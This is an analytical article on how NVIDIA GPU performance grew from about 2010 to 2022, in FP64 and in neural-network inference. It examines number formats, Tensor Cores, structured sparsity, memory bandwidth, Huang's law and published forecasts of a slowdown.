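NVIDIA probably left most FP64 units out of Maxwell because it used the same 28 nm process as Kepler, so there were no smaller transistors to make room for more units. Games and neural networks hardly use FP64 units, and the area saved helped NVIDIA raise peak FP32 performance at boost clocks by 36% over the K40 with only 13% more transistors.

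Scientific customers could keep buying Kepler. In 2014 NVIDIA released the K80, a card with two Kepler chips and a combined FP64 peak of up to 2.9 TFLOPS. In its P100 data sheet, NVIDIA later compared the P100 with the K80 on scientific programs and with the M40 only on AlexNet, a neural network.

The M40 shows that a GPU's FP64 performance depends on how many FP64 units the manufacturer chooses to include, as well as on what the process technology allows. It also makes a trend harder to fit, so Del Sozzo and colleagues distinguish GPUs with many FP64 units per SM from those with few.

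### Where the increase came from

The C2050 and its server version, the M2050, had 14 active SMs, each able to do 16 FP64 multiply-adds per cycle. The A100 has 108 active SMs with 32 FP64 units each. Their peaks are:

**C2050: 14 × 16 × 2 × 1.15 GHz = 515 GFLOPS**

**A100: 108 × 32 × 2 × 1.41 GHz = 9,746 GFLOPS**

Double-precision performance grew by a factor of 18.9 from 2010 to 2020. The number of double-precision units grew by a factor of 15.4 and the clock rate by a factor of 1.23. Because these factors multiply, their shares of the growth are best measured by their logarithms, which gives 93% for the units and 7% for the clock rate. The number of units grew 31% a year and the clock rate 2%.

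NVIDIA could afford more units because the number of transistors rose from 3 billion to 54.2 billion, or 18 times. Fermi's die was about 530 mm², so die area rose 1.56 times and density about 11.6 times. The whole increase can then be written as four factors:

**11.6 (density) × 1.56 (die area) × 0.85 (FP64 units per transistor) × 1.23 (clock) = 18.9**

Transistor density was by far the largest factor, so smaller transistors mattered a great deal even without Dennard scaling. NVIDIA could not repeat the gain from a larger die, because the A100 was already close to the maximum printable size.

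More transistors help only if the chip can power them. The power limit rose 1.7 times, from 238 to 400 watts, so peak FP64 performance per watt rose about 11 times. At a fixed voltage, each process generation allows only 1.4 times the performance for the same power, a rate Keckler also used in his keynote. Going from 40 nm to 7 nm takes about five generations, which gives a factor of 5.4. The remaining factor of two probably came from lower voltages, better transistors, more efficient memory and improved design.

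After 2017, ordinary FP64 performance grew more slowly than these averages. The A100, released three years after the V100, has 2.6 times as many transistors but only 1.35 times as many FP64 units, and its clock rate is 8% lower. Its ordinary FP64 performance is therefore only 24% higher. NVIDIA used many of the additional transistors for other purposes, including more powerful Tensor Cores and a cache that grew from 6 to 40 MB. Del Sozzo and colleagues conclude from data covering a longer period that FP64 units became a lower priority for NVIDIA.

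### FP64 Tensor Cores

The A100 was also the first NVIDIA GPU whose Tensor Cores could do FP64 arithmetic. They work at full FP64 precision, unlike the FP16 Tensor Cores used for neural networks. One instruction multiplies an 8×4 matrix by a 4×8 matrix and adds the result to a third matrix, which takes 256 multiply-adds. An ordinary instruction does 32 multiply-adds, one for each of 32 sets of data, so the chip fetches and decodes an eighth as many instructions for the same work. With the Tensor Cores, each SM can do 64 FP64 multiply-adds per cycle instead of 32, which doubles the A100's peak to 19.5 TFLOPS.

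With Tensor Cores included, FP64 performance rose 2.5 times from the V100 to the A100, or 36% a year. Whether growth slowed after 2017 depends on the program, because programs that spend most of their time multiplying large matrices can use the Tensor Cores, while those that mostly do other calculations are limited to 9.7 TFLOPS on the A100.

Linpack, the benchmark behind the Top 500 ranking of supercomputers, belongs to the group that benefits. It measures how fast a machine solves a very large system of equations, and most of the work is matrix multiplication. Results reported by Keckler for Tianhe-1A and by Dally and colleagues for the other machines give the following performance per GPU:

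| Supercomputer | Top 500 list | Number and generation of GPUs | Linpack result (PFLOPS) | Per GPU (TFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tianhe-1A | November 2010 | 7,168 Fermi | 2.6 | 0.36 |
| Titan | November 2012 | 18,688 Kepler | 17.6 | 0.94 |
| Summit | June 2018 | 27,648 Volta | 122.3 | 4.4 |
| Selene | June 2021 | 4,480 Ampere | 64 | 14.3 |

Selene achieved 14.3 TFLOPS per GPU, more than the A100 could reach without Tensor Cores, so the Tensor Cores must have done much of the computation. Linpack performance per GPU rose about 40-fold from Tianhe-1A to Selene, close to the 38-fold rise in peak performance from the C2050 to the A100 with Tensor Cores. The 40-fold figure slightly understates the improvement in GPUs, because CPUs contributed a larger share of Tianhe-1A's result than of Selene's.

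Energy efficiency improved almost as much. Tsubame 2.0, which Keckler described in 2011 as the most efficient machine of its class, ran at 1.2 PFLOPS on 1.3 megawatts, or about 1,080 pJ per operation. Selene used 2.6 megawatts, or 41 pJ per operation. Energy per operation had fallen 27-fold but was still twice the 20 pJ that NVIDIA's researchers had set as their goal.

### Testing the 35% figure

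Dally and colleagues list peaks of 750 GFLOPS for Fermi and 19.5 TFLOPS for the A100, which imply a 26-fold increase, but the same paper reports a 20-fold increase. The table shows the growth rate over ten years for each combination of starting and final figures.

| Fermi peak (TFLOPS) | A100 peak (TFLOPS) | Increase | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.515 | 9.7 | 19× | 34% |
| 0.515 | 19.5 | 38× | 44% |
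| 0.75 | 9.7 | 13× | 29% |
| 0.75 | 19.5 | 26× | 39% |

The first row is closest to the published result, which suggests that the 20-fold figure leaves out Tensor Cores and starts from a real product. The 750 GFLOPS figure is harder to match, because it would require all 16 SMs in Fermi's full design to run at about 1.46 GHz. NVIDIA's fastest Fermi card for data centers, the M2090 of 2011, had all 16 but ran at 1.3 GHz, for a peak of 665 GFLOPS. From that card to the A100, which reached 9.7 TFLOPS nine years later, performance grew 35% a year.

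The best estimate of annual growth in FP64 performance is therefore 34–35% for ordinary arithmetic and about 44% for matrix multiplication. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that Tensor Core operations belong in the same series as other arithmetic. Combining them suits a buyer who mainly runs matrix multiplications, but it would overstate the gains for many scientific programs.

### The memory limit

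Memory can keep a scientific program below these peaks, by an amount that depends on how many bytes the program has to fetch from main memory for each operation.

Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes 2 billion operations on 3 million numbers, including the results. In FP64, these numbers take 24 MB. If the cache holds them, the program moves only 0.012 bytes per operation, because it uses each number many times. Linpack also reuses its data this way, so it can keep the A100's arithmetic units busy.

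Simulations of heat, fluids or structures often solve equations in which each variable depends on only a few others. The matrix of coefficients is mostly zeros, so the program stores only the other entries. When it multiplies this matrix by a vector, it uses each stored entry for one multiplication and one addition. An FP64 entry occupies 8 bytes, so the program reads at least 4 bytes per operation. Dally and colleagues give the same ratio for HPCG, a benchmark that represents such programs, and estimate that scientific applications typically need 1 to 4 bytes per operation.

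The A100 can fetch 2,000 GB per second from memory, or about 0.1 bytes for each of the 19.5 trillion operations it can perform in that time. A program that needs 4 bytes per operation can therefore reach at most 500 GFLOPS, which is 2.6% of the peak with Tensor Cores and 5% of the peak without them. A program that needs 1 byte per operation could reach 2 TFLOPS.

Memory bandwidth also limited Fermi. In his talk on Echelon, Keckler reported that a system with a C2050 ran Linpack at over 300 GFLOPS but multiplied a sparse matrix (one that is mostly zeros) by a vector at only 8 GFLOPS. The sparse multiplication used 100–140 GB/s of the 145 GB/s available, so more arithmetic units would have made little difference. The GPU still did it four times as fast as a four-core conventional processor, largely because its memory was faster.

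For a program limited by memory, bandwidth is a better measure of progress than peak FP64 performance. Bandwidth rose from 144 to 2,000 GB/s over the decade, or 30% a year. The 2,000 GB/s figure is for a later version of the A100, and using the first version's 1,555 GB/s gives 27% a year. From the V100 to the later A100, bandwidth rose by a factor of 2.2, while ordinary peak FP64 performance rose by a factor of only 1.24.

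Memory improved differently from how NVIDIA's researchers had projected in 2011. They expected each data connection to a memory chip to speed up from 4 to 50 gigabits per second by 2017, though VanOrden noted that their article was vague about how. The P100 instead used high-bandwidth memory, which has far more connections. According to AnandTech, it had 4,096 connections at 1.4 gigabits per second each, for a total of about 720 GB/s. The 2011 article had also proposed stacking memory chips, which the Echelon design relied on. Dally and colleagues expected that scientific programs would need further advances in packaging and memory design to keep getting faster.

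## Inference performance from 2012 to 2022

NVIDIA's peak figures for neural-network inference rose 317-fold from 2012 to 2020 and about 1,000-fold by 2022, so performance doubled every year for a decade. Performance in FP32, the format the first chip in the series used, rose only 17-fold over the same ten years. The rest of the gain came from shorter number formats, Tensor Cores and hardware that skips zeros. Skipping zeros accounts for a factor of two, which few users obtain in practice.

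### The series chip by chip

Dally (2023) presented the following peak performance figures in *Hardware for Deep Learning* at Hot Chips, an annual conference for chip designers. The arithmetic column shows which operation is counted in each figure.

| GPU | Year | Peak (trillions of operations per second) | Arithmetic | Gain over previous chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X (Kepler) | 2012 | 3.94 | FP32 | |
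| M40 (Maxwell) | 2015 | 6.84 | FP32 | 1.7× |
| P100 (Pascal) | 2016 | 21.2 | FP16 | 3.1× |
| V100 (Volta) | 2017 | 125 | FP16, Tensor Cores | 5.9× |
| Quadro RTX 8000 (Turing) | 2018 | 261 | INT8, Tensor Cores | 2.1× |
| A100 (Ampere) | 2020 | 1,248 | INT8, Tensor Cores, sparse | 4.8× |
| H100 (Hopper) | 2022 | about 4,000 | FP8 or INT8, Tensor Cores, sparse | 3.2× |

From the K20X to the A100, annual growth was:

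**(1,248 ÷ 3.94)^(1/8) − 1 = 317^(1/8) − 1 = 105%**

Extending the series to the H100 gives a 1,015-fold gain over ten years, or 100% a year. The Chip Letter, a newsletter about the chip industry, counts eleven years because it ends the period at the date of Dally's talk, which lowers the rate to 87%.

The M40's gain over the K20X came from 14% more cores and a 52% faster clock, not from a new number format. In a talk at the National University of Singapore, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally said the Maxwell generation introduced FP16, but the 6.84 TFLOPS listed for the Maxwell M40 is its FP32 peak. Dally and colleagues place the introduction of FP16 in Pascal, which fits the figures better. The Pascal P100 reached 10.6 TFLOPS in FP32 and twice that in FP16.

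The V100 brought the largest jump, because its Tensor Cores could do 1,024 operations per cycle in each of its 80 SMs:

**80 × 1,024 × 1.53 GHz = 125 TFLOPS**

The P100 ran FP16 at twice its FP32 rate. At that ratio, the V100 would have reached only 31 TFLOPS in FP16, but its Tensor Cores raised the peak to four times that. According to *NVIDIA Tensor Core Evolution* (Patel and Chen, 2025), NVIDIA added the Tensor Cores only a few months before it finished the design. Google had begun using its own chip for neural networks, the TPU, in 2015.

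The Turing entry is a workstation card, and most of its gain over the V100 came from the move from FP16 to INT8. *Deep Learning Hardware* (Dally, 2022) lists the card's FP16 peak as 130 TFLOPS, 4% above the V100's, and its memory bandwidth as 672 GB/s, a quarter below the V100's. The card's INT8 peak is twice its FP16 peak.

The A100's dense INT8 peak was 624 TOPS, 2.4 times Turing's, and sparsity doubled it. The H100's peak was also for 8-bit numbers with sparsity, so its gain over the A100 came from having 22% more SMs, doing twice as many operations per SM in each cycle, and running its Tensor Cores at a 30% higher clock speed.

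The choice of format also affects the trend. Dally's 2022 slides also list a sparse peak of 2,496 TOPS for the A100 in INT4, a 4-bit integer format. Using that figure would put growth from 2012 to 2020 at 124% a year, but the H100 would be only 1.6 times as fast as the A100, because the H100's Tensor Core instructions dropped INT4. Patel and Chen report that methods for running large language models in INT4 appeared about four years after Turing introduced the hardware, when NVIDIA was already abandoning the format. INT8 is therefore the better choice for the A100, since a peak in a format with little software support is of little use.

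### How Huang's law got its name

In March 2018, Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, told the company's annual conference that GPU simulations of molecules had become 25 times faster in five years. He compared this with a tenfold gain under Moore's law and said "there's a new law going on". The magazine IEEE Spectrum called it "Huang's Law" in its report on the speech. According to Perry's *Move Over Moore's Law, Make Way For Huang's Law*, Huang wanted to count advances in algorithms, architecture, memory and connections between chips, as well as in circuits.

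The name reached a wider audience in 2020, when Christopher Mims used it in the Wall Street Journal. Mims cited Dally for the 317-fold gain, which he dated from November 2012 to May 2020. That is growth of 116% a year over seven and a half years. Merritt, in *Heeding Huang's Law*, a post on NVIDIA's blog, also credits IEEE Spectrum with the name and the Wall Street Journal with popularizing it.

These accounts describe different laws. Huang's example was a 25-fold gain in five years on a scientific simulation, or 90% a year. Mims wrote that the performance of AI chips "more than double[s]" every two years, which requires growth of only 41% a year. NVIDIA later used the name for a stronger claim. In *NVIDIA Chief Scientist Highlights New AI Research in GTC Keynote*, Merritt defined it as the prediction that GPUs will double AI performance every year. Performance grew 79% a year from the A100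 to the H100, which satisfies Mims's version but not NVIDIA's.

Huang's comparison also used a generous version of Moore's law, a tenfold gain in five years, which means doubling every 18 months. Doubling every two years gives a gain of 5.7 times over the same period.

### Shorter number formats

A chip multiplies binary numbers much as people do long multiplication, by multiplying every digit of one number by every digit of the other and adding the results. Two 8-digit numbers need 64 one-digit products and two 4-digit numbers need 16, so halving the length reduces the work to about a quarter.

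For floating-point numbers, this applies to the significand, which consists of the mantissa and a leading 1 that the format does not store. The exponents only need adding. FP32 has a 24-bit significand, so a multiplication takes 24² = 576 one-bit products. This is 4.8 times as many as the 11² = 121 for FP16, which has an 11-bit significand.

Dally's 2023 slides give the energy and area of individual circuits on a 45 nm process:

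| Format | Multiplication (pJ) | Multiplier area (µm²) | Addition (pJ) | Adder area (µm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 3.7 | 7,700 | 0.9 | 4,184 |
| FP16 | 1.1 | 1,640 | 0.4 | 1,360 |
| INT32 | 3.1 | 3,495 | 0.1 | 137 |
| INT8 | 0.2 | 282 | 0.03 | 36 |

The FP32 multiplier is 4.7 times as large as the FP16 one, almost exactly the ratio of their squared significand lengths, but it uses only 3.4 times the energy. Going from 32-bit to 8-bit integers should reduce a multiplier's energy and area by a factor of 16, and in the table they fall by factors of 15.5 and 12.4, respectively. The reductions are smaller for integer addition because its energy and area are roughly proportional to the number of bits.

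Neural networks mostly multiply numbers and add the products to a running total. In FP32, each multiplication and addition takes 3.7 + 0.9 = 4.6 pJ of energy. An INT8 multiplication followed by a 32-bit integer addition takes 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 pJ, about a fifteenth as much. The total needs 32 bits because the sum of many 8-bit products would not fit in fewer bits.

Peak performance rises less than this when a chip switches formats. FP16 ran at twice the FP32 rate on the P100, and INT8 ran at twice the FP16 rate on Turing and the A100, so the two changes together multiplied the peak by 4. A likely reason is that the same wiring can supply the arithmetic units with only twice as many numbers each time their length halves. A 32-bit register, for example, holds two FP16 numbers or four INT8 numbers. Smaller multipliers still free area and power for additional units.

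Shorter formats also save energy on memory. According to Dally's slides, a 32-bit read from main memory uses 640 pJ, about 170 times the energy of an FP32 multiplication. One such read can fetch four 8-bit numbers, so the energy per number falls by a factor of 4, compared with about 15 for the arithmetic. A program that spends most of its energy on memory therefore benefits less than the arithmetic figures imply.

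According to Patel and Chen, the H100's Tensor Cores add eight-bit (FP8) products at a precision of about 22 bits instead of 32. Developers who train a network in FP8 therefore have to move partial sums to the CUDA cores periodically to protect accuracy. NVIDIA's software also runs some parts of a network in 16-bit formats, for which the H100's peak is half as high, so a network that needs this mixture cannot reach 4,000 TFLOPS even in theory.

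### Complex instructions

Before a GPU does arithmetic, it has to fetch and decode an instruction and fetch its operands. Dally estimates that this takes about 30 pJ on a 45 nm process, 20 times the 1.5 pJ that an FP16 multiply-add takes. An instruction that does more arithmetic spreads the 30 pJ over more operations.

The table applies Dally's energy figures to four instructions. HFMA does one FP16 multiply-add. HDP4A multiplies four pairs of FP16 numbers and adds the products. HMMA, the original Tensor Core instruction, works on 4×4 FP16 matrices, and IMMA is its counterpart for 8×8 INT8 matrices.

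| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead (pJ) | Overhead relative to arithmetic | Total per operation (pJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFMA | 2 | 1.5 | 30 | 2,000% | 15.8 |
| HDP4A | 8 | 6 | 30 | 500% | 4.5 |
| HMMA | 128 | 110 | 30 | 27% | 1.1 |
| IMMA | 1,024 | 160 | 30 | 19% | 0.19 |

An FP16 operation takes 15.8 pJ with HFMA and 1.1 pJ with HMMA, about a fourteenth as much, although the arithmetic itself uses nearly the same energy in both. IMMA reduces the total by a further factor of six, mostly because it uses the INT8 format, which takes less energy.

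Dally's slides list the overhead as 22% for HMMA and 16% for IMMA. Those figures are close to the overhead's share of the total energy (21% and 16%), whereas his 2,000% and 500% are relative to the arithmetic energy alone. The difference hardly affects the argument. Treating the overhead as a constant 30 pJ is a larger simplification, since HMMA works on 48 input numbers and HFMA on three, and fetching more numbers should take more energy.

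Matrix instructions reuse the numbers they fetch. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes 64 multiplications but only 32 inputs, so each input is used four times. Multiplying two n×n matrices takes n³ multiplications and 2n² inputs, so reuse grows in proportion to n. Patel and Chen give this as the reason NVIDIA made Tensor Cores larger instead of just adding more of them. The V100 has eight Tensor Cores in each SM, and each does 64 multiply-adds per cycle. The A100 has four in each SM, but each does 256, which doubles the total per SM.

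Complex instructions also let a GPU approach the efficiency of a chip built only for neural networks while remaining able to run other programs. This method can save little more energy, however, because eliminating IMMA's overhead would cut its energy use by only 16%. In his 2026 talk, Dally put the overhead on NVIDIA's current GPUs at about 11%.

### Structured sparsity

Many weights in a trained network are close to zero, and developers can often remove them without reducing its accuracy. But if the removed weights are scattered at random, finding the remaining ones takes time and energy, and Dally warned in his 2022 slides that this irregularity can easily cancel the savings in arithmetic. The A100 avoids the problem by using a fixed pattern of removed weights. *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (Mishra, Albericio Latorre and colleagues, 2021) describes the pattern in detail.

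Suppose four neighboring weights are 0.9, −0.1, 0.2 and −0.7. To fit the 2:4 pattern, the developer keeps 0.9 and −0.7, the two furthest from zero. The chip stores each of these values with a 2-bit index that records its position in the group. It uses the indexes to pick the first and fourth of the corresponding inputs, and does two multiplications instead of four. Because the indexes take up space, the memory saving is less than half. A group shrinks from 64 bits to 36 with 16-bit weights, and from 32 bits to 20 with 8-bit weights.

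The pattern requires extra training. Mishra and colleagues at NVIDIA recommended repeating the original training, starting from the remaining weights and holding the others at zero. This doubles the training time, but a company may recover the cost if it runs the network for long enough.

Most of the networks they tested lost little or no accuracy. ResNet-50, an image classifier, scored 76.1% before pruning and 76.2% afterward. BERT-Large, a language model, had the same score on a question-answering test with and without sparsity. Smaller networks with fewer weights to spare lost accuracy at first. MobileNet v2 dropped from 71.6% to 69.6%, but recovered when the researchers rearranged its weights before pruning so that fewer large values fell into the same group. An image-sharpening network's error score rose from 14.65 to 16.60 even after retraining. The tests predate most of today's large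 language models, for which repeating the full training would be very expensive.

The speedup from sparsity depends on the size of the matrices. Mishra and colleagues found that large INT8 multiplications on the A100 ran almost twice as fast with sparsity, but smaller ones gained less. *SpenseGPT* (2026) reports the same pattern for a 32-billion-parameter language model on NVIDIA's later B200. Sparsity made multiplication up to twice as fast when the GPU processed many tokens at once, but could make it slower when there were few.

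Few companies use 2:4 sparsity to serve models. Patel and Chen wrote in 2025 that most AI laboratories, apart from some in China, ignored it in production. They blamed the difficulty of keeping models accurate, poorly optimized software and the H100's power limit, and urged NVIDIA to stop quoting sparse figures until leading open models could benefit from sparsity. According to Qin's *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (2026), the developers of vLLM and LLM Compressor, two widely used open-source programs for running and compressing language models, removed support for 2:4 in 2026 because so few people relied on it.

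Qin's measurements help explain this. On an H100, dense FP8 and sparse FP16 both have a theoretical peak rate twice that of dense FP16. In the model's linear layers, dense FP8 was about 1.35 times as fast as sparse FP16. It was also more accurate, as sparse FP16 had 5 to 16 times the error across the matrix multiplications in two language models. Using a shorter format changes every number slightly, while pruning discards two numbers from each group of four, including large ones if the group has more than two.

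Sparsity is more useful once a model runs in the shortest format its GPU supports. Adding it to FP8 made linear layers on the H100 about 1.4 times as fast. In one test, a complete language model processed prompts 27% faster with no clear loss on a set of school math problems, after its developers had retrained it on 13 billion tokens. A company that can afford such retraining can benefit, but the speedup is well below the factor of two in the peak figure.

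Without sparsity, inference performance rose 158-fold from the K20X to the A100, or 88% a year. From the K20X to the H100 it rose about 500-fold, or 86% a year.

### Dally's division of the thousandfold gain

At Hot Chips in 2023, Dally attributed the gain from the K20X to the H100 to four sources. The shares below use logarithms, as they did for the FP64 gain. Number formats contributed a factor of 16 to the 1,000-fold gain, so their share is ln 16 ÷ ln 1,000 = 40%.

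| Source | Gain | Share of the gain | Equivalent annual growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16× | 40% | 32% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× | 37% | 29% |
| Process | 2.5× | 13% | 10% |
| Sparsity | 2× | 10% | 7% |
| Total | 1,000× | 100% | 100% |

The estimate for formats agrees with the energy figures, since an INT8 multiply-add uses about a fifteenth of the energy of an FP32 one. The evidence for 12.5 is weaker. Going from HFMA to HMMA reduces energy per operation by a similar factor, about 14, but 12.5 is also exactly 1,000 divided by 16, 2.5 and 2. Dally may have calculated it that way, in which case it includes any improvement he did not list.

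Another method compares the published peaks at each step. Halving the length of the numbers twice multiplied the peak by 4, Tensor Cores on the V100 multiplied it by another 4, and sparsity by 2. Together these changes account for a factor of 32, and another factor of about 32 came from adding more or larger arithmetic units and running them faster. Dally credits part of that second factor to formats and instructions, because they reduced the chip area and energy each operation needed, which let NVIDIA fit and power more units. His method better explains why the gain was possible, while comparing peaks shows more directly what a user gets by changing formats on a given chip.

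### Transistor density, power and memory

Dally's estimate that process contributed a small share of the improvement depends on measuring process gains by energy. In his 2026 talk, he said that he had used performance per watt and that the spacing of the wires on a chip had shrunk by a little less than a factor of three between the 28 nm and 4 nm processes. At a constant voltage, energy per operation falls roughly in proportion to length, so a gain of 2.5 to 3 times is reasonable. TSMC's figures are more favorable and imply that energy use fell by a factor of up to 3.2 between 16 nm and 5 nm alone.

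NVIDIA could not have gained much more by adopting new manufacturing processes sooner. The H100 used TSMC's 5 nm technology, and TSMC only began initial production of the next process in late 2022 (StatNano, 2023, reprinting IEEE Spectrum's report on Dally's talk).

Smaller transistors also made room for more hardware. The K20X had 7.1 billion transistors on a die of about 550 mm², and the H100 had 80 billion on 814 mm². Transistor density rose 7.6-fold, or 22% a year, more than twice the growth rate of Dally's process factor. At the K20X's density, the H100's transistors would cover about 6,200 mm², more than seven times the area of the largest die a manufacturer could print.

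This supports the technology journalist Joel Hruska's 2020 objection that Huang's law could not exist independently of Moore's law. The Chip Letter replies that progress without Moore's law would have been slower but still dramatic. The figures are compatible with both points. Shorter formats and matrix instructions would have improved even a 28 nm chip, but NVIDIA could not have fitted the H100's arithmetic units and cache on such a chip.

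Dally's list also leaves out die area, which rose about 1.5 times. Power rose more, from 235 watts for the K20X to 700 for the H100, so peak performance per watt improved about 340-fold, or 79% a year. Dally explains formats, instructions and process mainly by the energy they save, and sparsity also reduces energy per useful operation. If the four factors were all energy savings, performance per watt should have risen 1,000-fold, about three times the actual gain. Either some of the factors are too high, or other energy use, such as moving data, rose and offset part of the savings. In *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), Dally lists efficiency separately from performance and adds die size as a factor when he extends the series to a 5,000-fold gain.

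The four factors do not include memory bandwidth, which rose 14-fold, from 250 GB/s on the K20X to about 3,400 GB/s on the H100. Because an 8-bit weight is a quarter the size of an FP32 weight, the H100 can read 54 times as many 8-bit weights per second as the K20X can read FP32 weights.

Memory bandwidth limits some inference. When a language model writes a reply for a single user, the GPU must read each weight it needs for every new token, and uses it for only one multiplication and one addition. With 8-bit weights, the H100 can read 3.4 trillion weights per second, enough for 6.8 trillion operations per second, or 0.17% of its sparse peak. By this measure, performance grew 49% a year from 2012 to 2022, about half the growth rate of the peak figures. When the GPU serves many users at once, it can use each weight several times per read, which brings performance closer to the peak.

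## Forecasts of a slowdown made between 2019 and 2023

Between 2019 and 2023, researchers published four forecasts of how growth in chip performance would slow or stop. They disagreed mainly about what would limit growth first. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, argued that designers would run short of improvements once transistors stopped getting better. Dally and colleagues (2021) also expected designs to mature, but while transistors were still improving. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu (2022), in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, treated transistor size as the limit. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, treated energy as the limit.

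| Forecast | Limiting factor | Measure | Prediction | Weakest assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuchs and Wentzlaff | Design ideas, after transistors stop improving | Frame rates in games | 1.4–2.5 times more performance | 5 nm is the last process |
| Dally and colleagues | Design ideas, while transistors still improve | Peak inference performance | Growth falls from over 100% to 35% a year | Technology alone can provide 35% |
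| Epoch AI | Transistor size | Peak FP32 performance without Tensor Cores | Plateau at 100–1,000 TFLOPS between 2027 and 2035 | Process names measure transistor size |
| Ho and colleagues | Energy | 4-bit operations per joule | About 200 times the H100's efficiency | Memory uses no energy |

### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff, then at Princeton University, wanted to know how much of a new chip's gain came from its transistors and how much from specialization, meaning everything designers and programmers do to suit a chip to one kind of work. They defined:

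**specialization return = total gain ÷ gain expected from the transistors**

Chips for mining Bitcoin, which repeat one fixed calculation, are a simple example. Between late 2012 and mid-2016, their output per square millimeter rose about 510-fold. Better transistors accounted for a factor of 307, so the specialization return was only about 1.7.

To estimate the transistors' contribution, the researchers fitted formulas to data sheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. One formula gives the number of transistors in billions from the die area in mm² and the process in nm:

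**transistors = 4.99 × (area ÷ process²)^0.877**

The formula gives an estimate of 106 billion transistors for an 815 mm² die on a 5 nm process. The H100, which came out three years later with a die of almost exactly that size, has 80 billion, so the estimate was about a third too high. A second formula gives the maximum number of transistors that can be active at a given power. An 800 mm² chip at 5 nm could do about 1,000 times the work of a 25 mm² chip at 45 nm with no power limit, but only about 300 times as much with a limit of 800 watts.

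Fuchs and Wentzlaff then applied the method to GPUs running 24 computer games. From the 65 nm process to the 16 nm process, frame rates rose 13 to 16 times, but the specialization return was only 1.0 to 1.6. In Crysis 3, frame rates rose about fourfold in six years while the return fell to 0.95, so newer GPUs used their transistors slightly less effectively than older ones. The first designs on a new process usually had a lower return than the last designs on the old one, and later designs made up the loss.

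A rough version of the same calculation gives a very different result for inference. The H100 has 11.3 times as many transistors as the K20X of 2012 and runs its Tensor Cores at 2.5 times the K20X's clock rate, so more and faster transistors account for a gain of about 28-fold. Peak inference performance rose about 1,000-fold, which leaves a specialization return of 36, or 18 without sparsity. The games in the study used neither shorter number formats nor Tensor Cores.

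Fuchs and Wentzlaff saw a smaller version of this in neural networks on FPGAs, chips whose circuits users can reconfigure. The specialization return there had risen by a factor of up to six within a few years. They attributed the rise to the field being new and expected the return to level off as the field matured.

"The Accelerator Wall" (2019) projected a ceiling by plotting performance against the physical capability of each chip, drawing a curve through the best results, and extending it to the best chip thought possible. For GPUs, this was an 815 mm² die on a 5 nm process, running at 1.5 GHz and using 345 watts. If performance kept rising in proportion to physical capability, games would run 2.5 times as fast as on the best existing GPUs. If it rose only with the logarithm of capability, they would run 1.4 times as fast. Energy efficiency would improve by a factor of 1.4 to 1.7. The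 ceiling for neural networks on FPGAs was higher, at 2.1 to 3.4 times existing performance.

The choice of 5 nm as the last process came from a 2017 industry roadmap, but TSMC has since moved to 3 nm and 2 nm. The power limit was also too low, since the H100 uses twice as much. The numerical ceiling is therefore out of date, but the argument behind it does not depend on when transistors stop improving. Fuchs and Wentzlaff described the argument as a paradox in a post on the blog Computer Architecture Today. A task justifies its own chip when it is popular, stable and highly parallel, but engineers soon find a near-optimal design for such a task, so the "optimization gains are non-recurring".

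### The 2021 forecast from NVIDIA

Dally and colleagues applied similar reasoning to inference two years later, extending two trends without building a model. They expected FP64 performance to keep growing at about 35% a year, "with some slowing", as transistors continued to shrink. They expected inference performance to more than double every year for "the next several generations", after which its growth would fall to the same 35% "as architecture matures".

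The forecasters reasoned that NVIDIA had achieved the faster trend largely through changes it could make only once, such as moving from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers, removing particular instruction overhead, and skipping zeros.

If new manufacturing processes improve performance by 35% a year and better design can still improve it tenfold in total, average growth depends on how quickly NVIDIA uses up the design gain. Growth would average 114% a year if that takes five years (1.35 × 10^(1/5) − 1), 70% if it takes ten, and 51% if it takes twenty. After that, growth would be 35% a year.

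The gain that remained in 2021 can be estimated from the A100, which already had 8-bit arithmetic, large matrix instructions and sparsity. Removing the remaining instruction overhead would have improved efficiency by a factor of about 1.2. Moving to 4-bit numbers would have doubled the peak, for a combined factor of 2.4. If technology improves performance by 35% a year, designers need to contribute a further factor of 2 ÷ 1.35 = 1.48 each year to double it annually. A factor of 2.4 would sustain that rate for 2.2 years. Using 1-bit numbers would extend this to 5.7 years, but few networks work well at that precision.

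Dally himself credited the move from 32 to 8 bits with a larger gain, a factor of 16, or 4 for each halving. At that rate, 4-bit numbers would sustain annual doubling for about four years. "Several generations" of doubling therefore required either numbers shorter than 4 bits or another source of growth, such as larger packages, more power or new design ideas.

There is good evidence that changing number formats gave a separate, one-time boost. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that the performance of 47 AI chips in a fixed format grew 35% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. Moving from ordinary FP32 to FP16 on Tensor Cores brought a further tenfold gain. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* gives 36% a year for 16-bit arithmetic. Dally and colleagues expected growth in inference performance to slow to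 almost the same rate.

However, growth in a fixed format also includes gains from larger dies and higher power limits. TSMC's recent processes improved energy efficiency by only about 15% a year, and transistor counts per NVIDIA die grew about 26% a year. Growth from technology alone would probably be below 35%.

*Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, estimates an even smaller contribution from new processes. It divides a program's running time into work limited by arithmetic, by memory bandwidth and by delays. For a typical large language model, the shares are 64%, 26% and 10%. Moving an 800 mm² chip from 12 nm to 3 nm would make the arithmetic 14.5 times as fast and shorten the delays by a factor of about 2.6, but would leave memory bandwidth unchanged:

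**speedup = 1 ÷ (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) = 2.9**

NVIDIA took nine years to go from 12 nm with the V100 to 3 nm with Rubin, so a gain of 2.9 times equals 13% a year. This figure covers only the effect of the manufacturing process. Actual GPUs have improved more because NVIDIA also gave them faster memory.

In simulations reported in the same article, a specialized 12 nm design called Galileo outperformed both the 7 nm A100 and the 5 nm H100 on deep learning. If the result is right, GPU designs were still far from mature, though a simulation is weaker evidence than a working chip.

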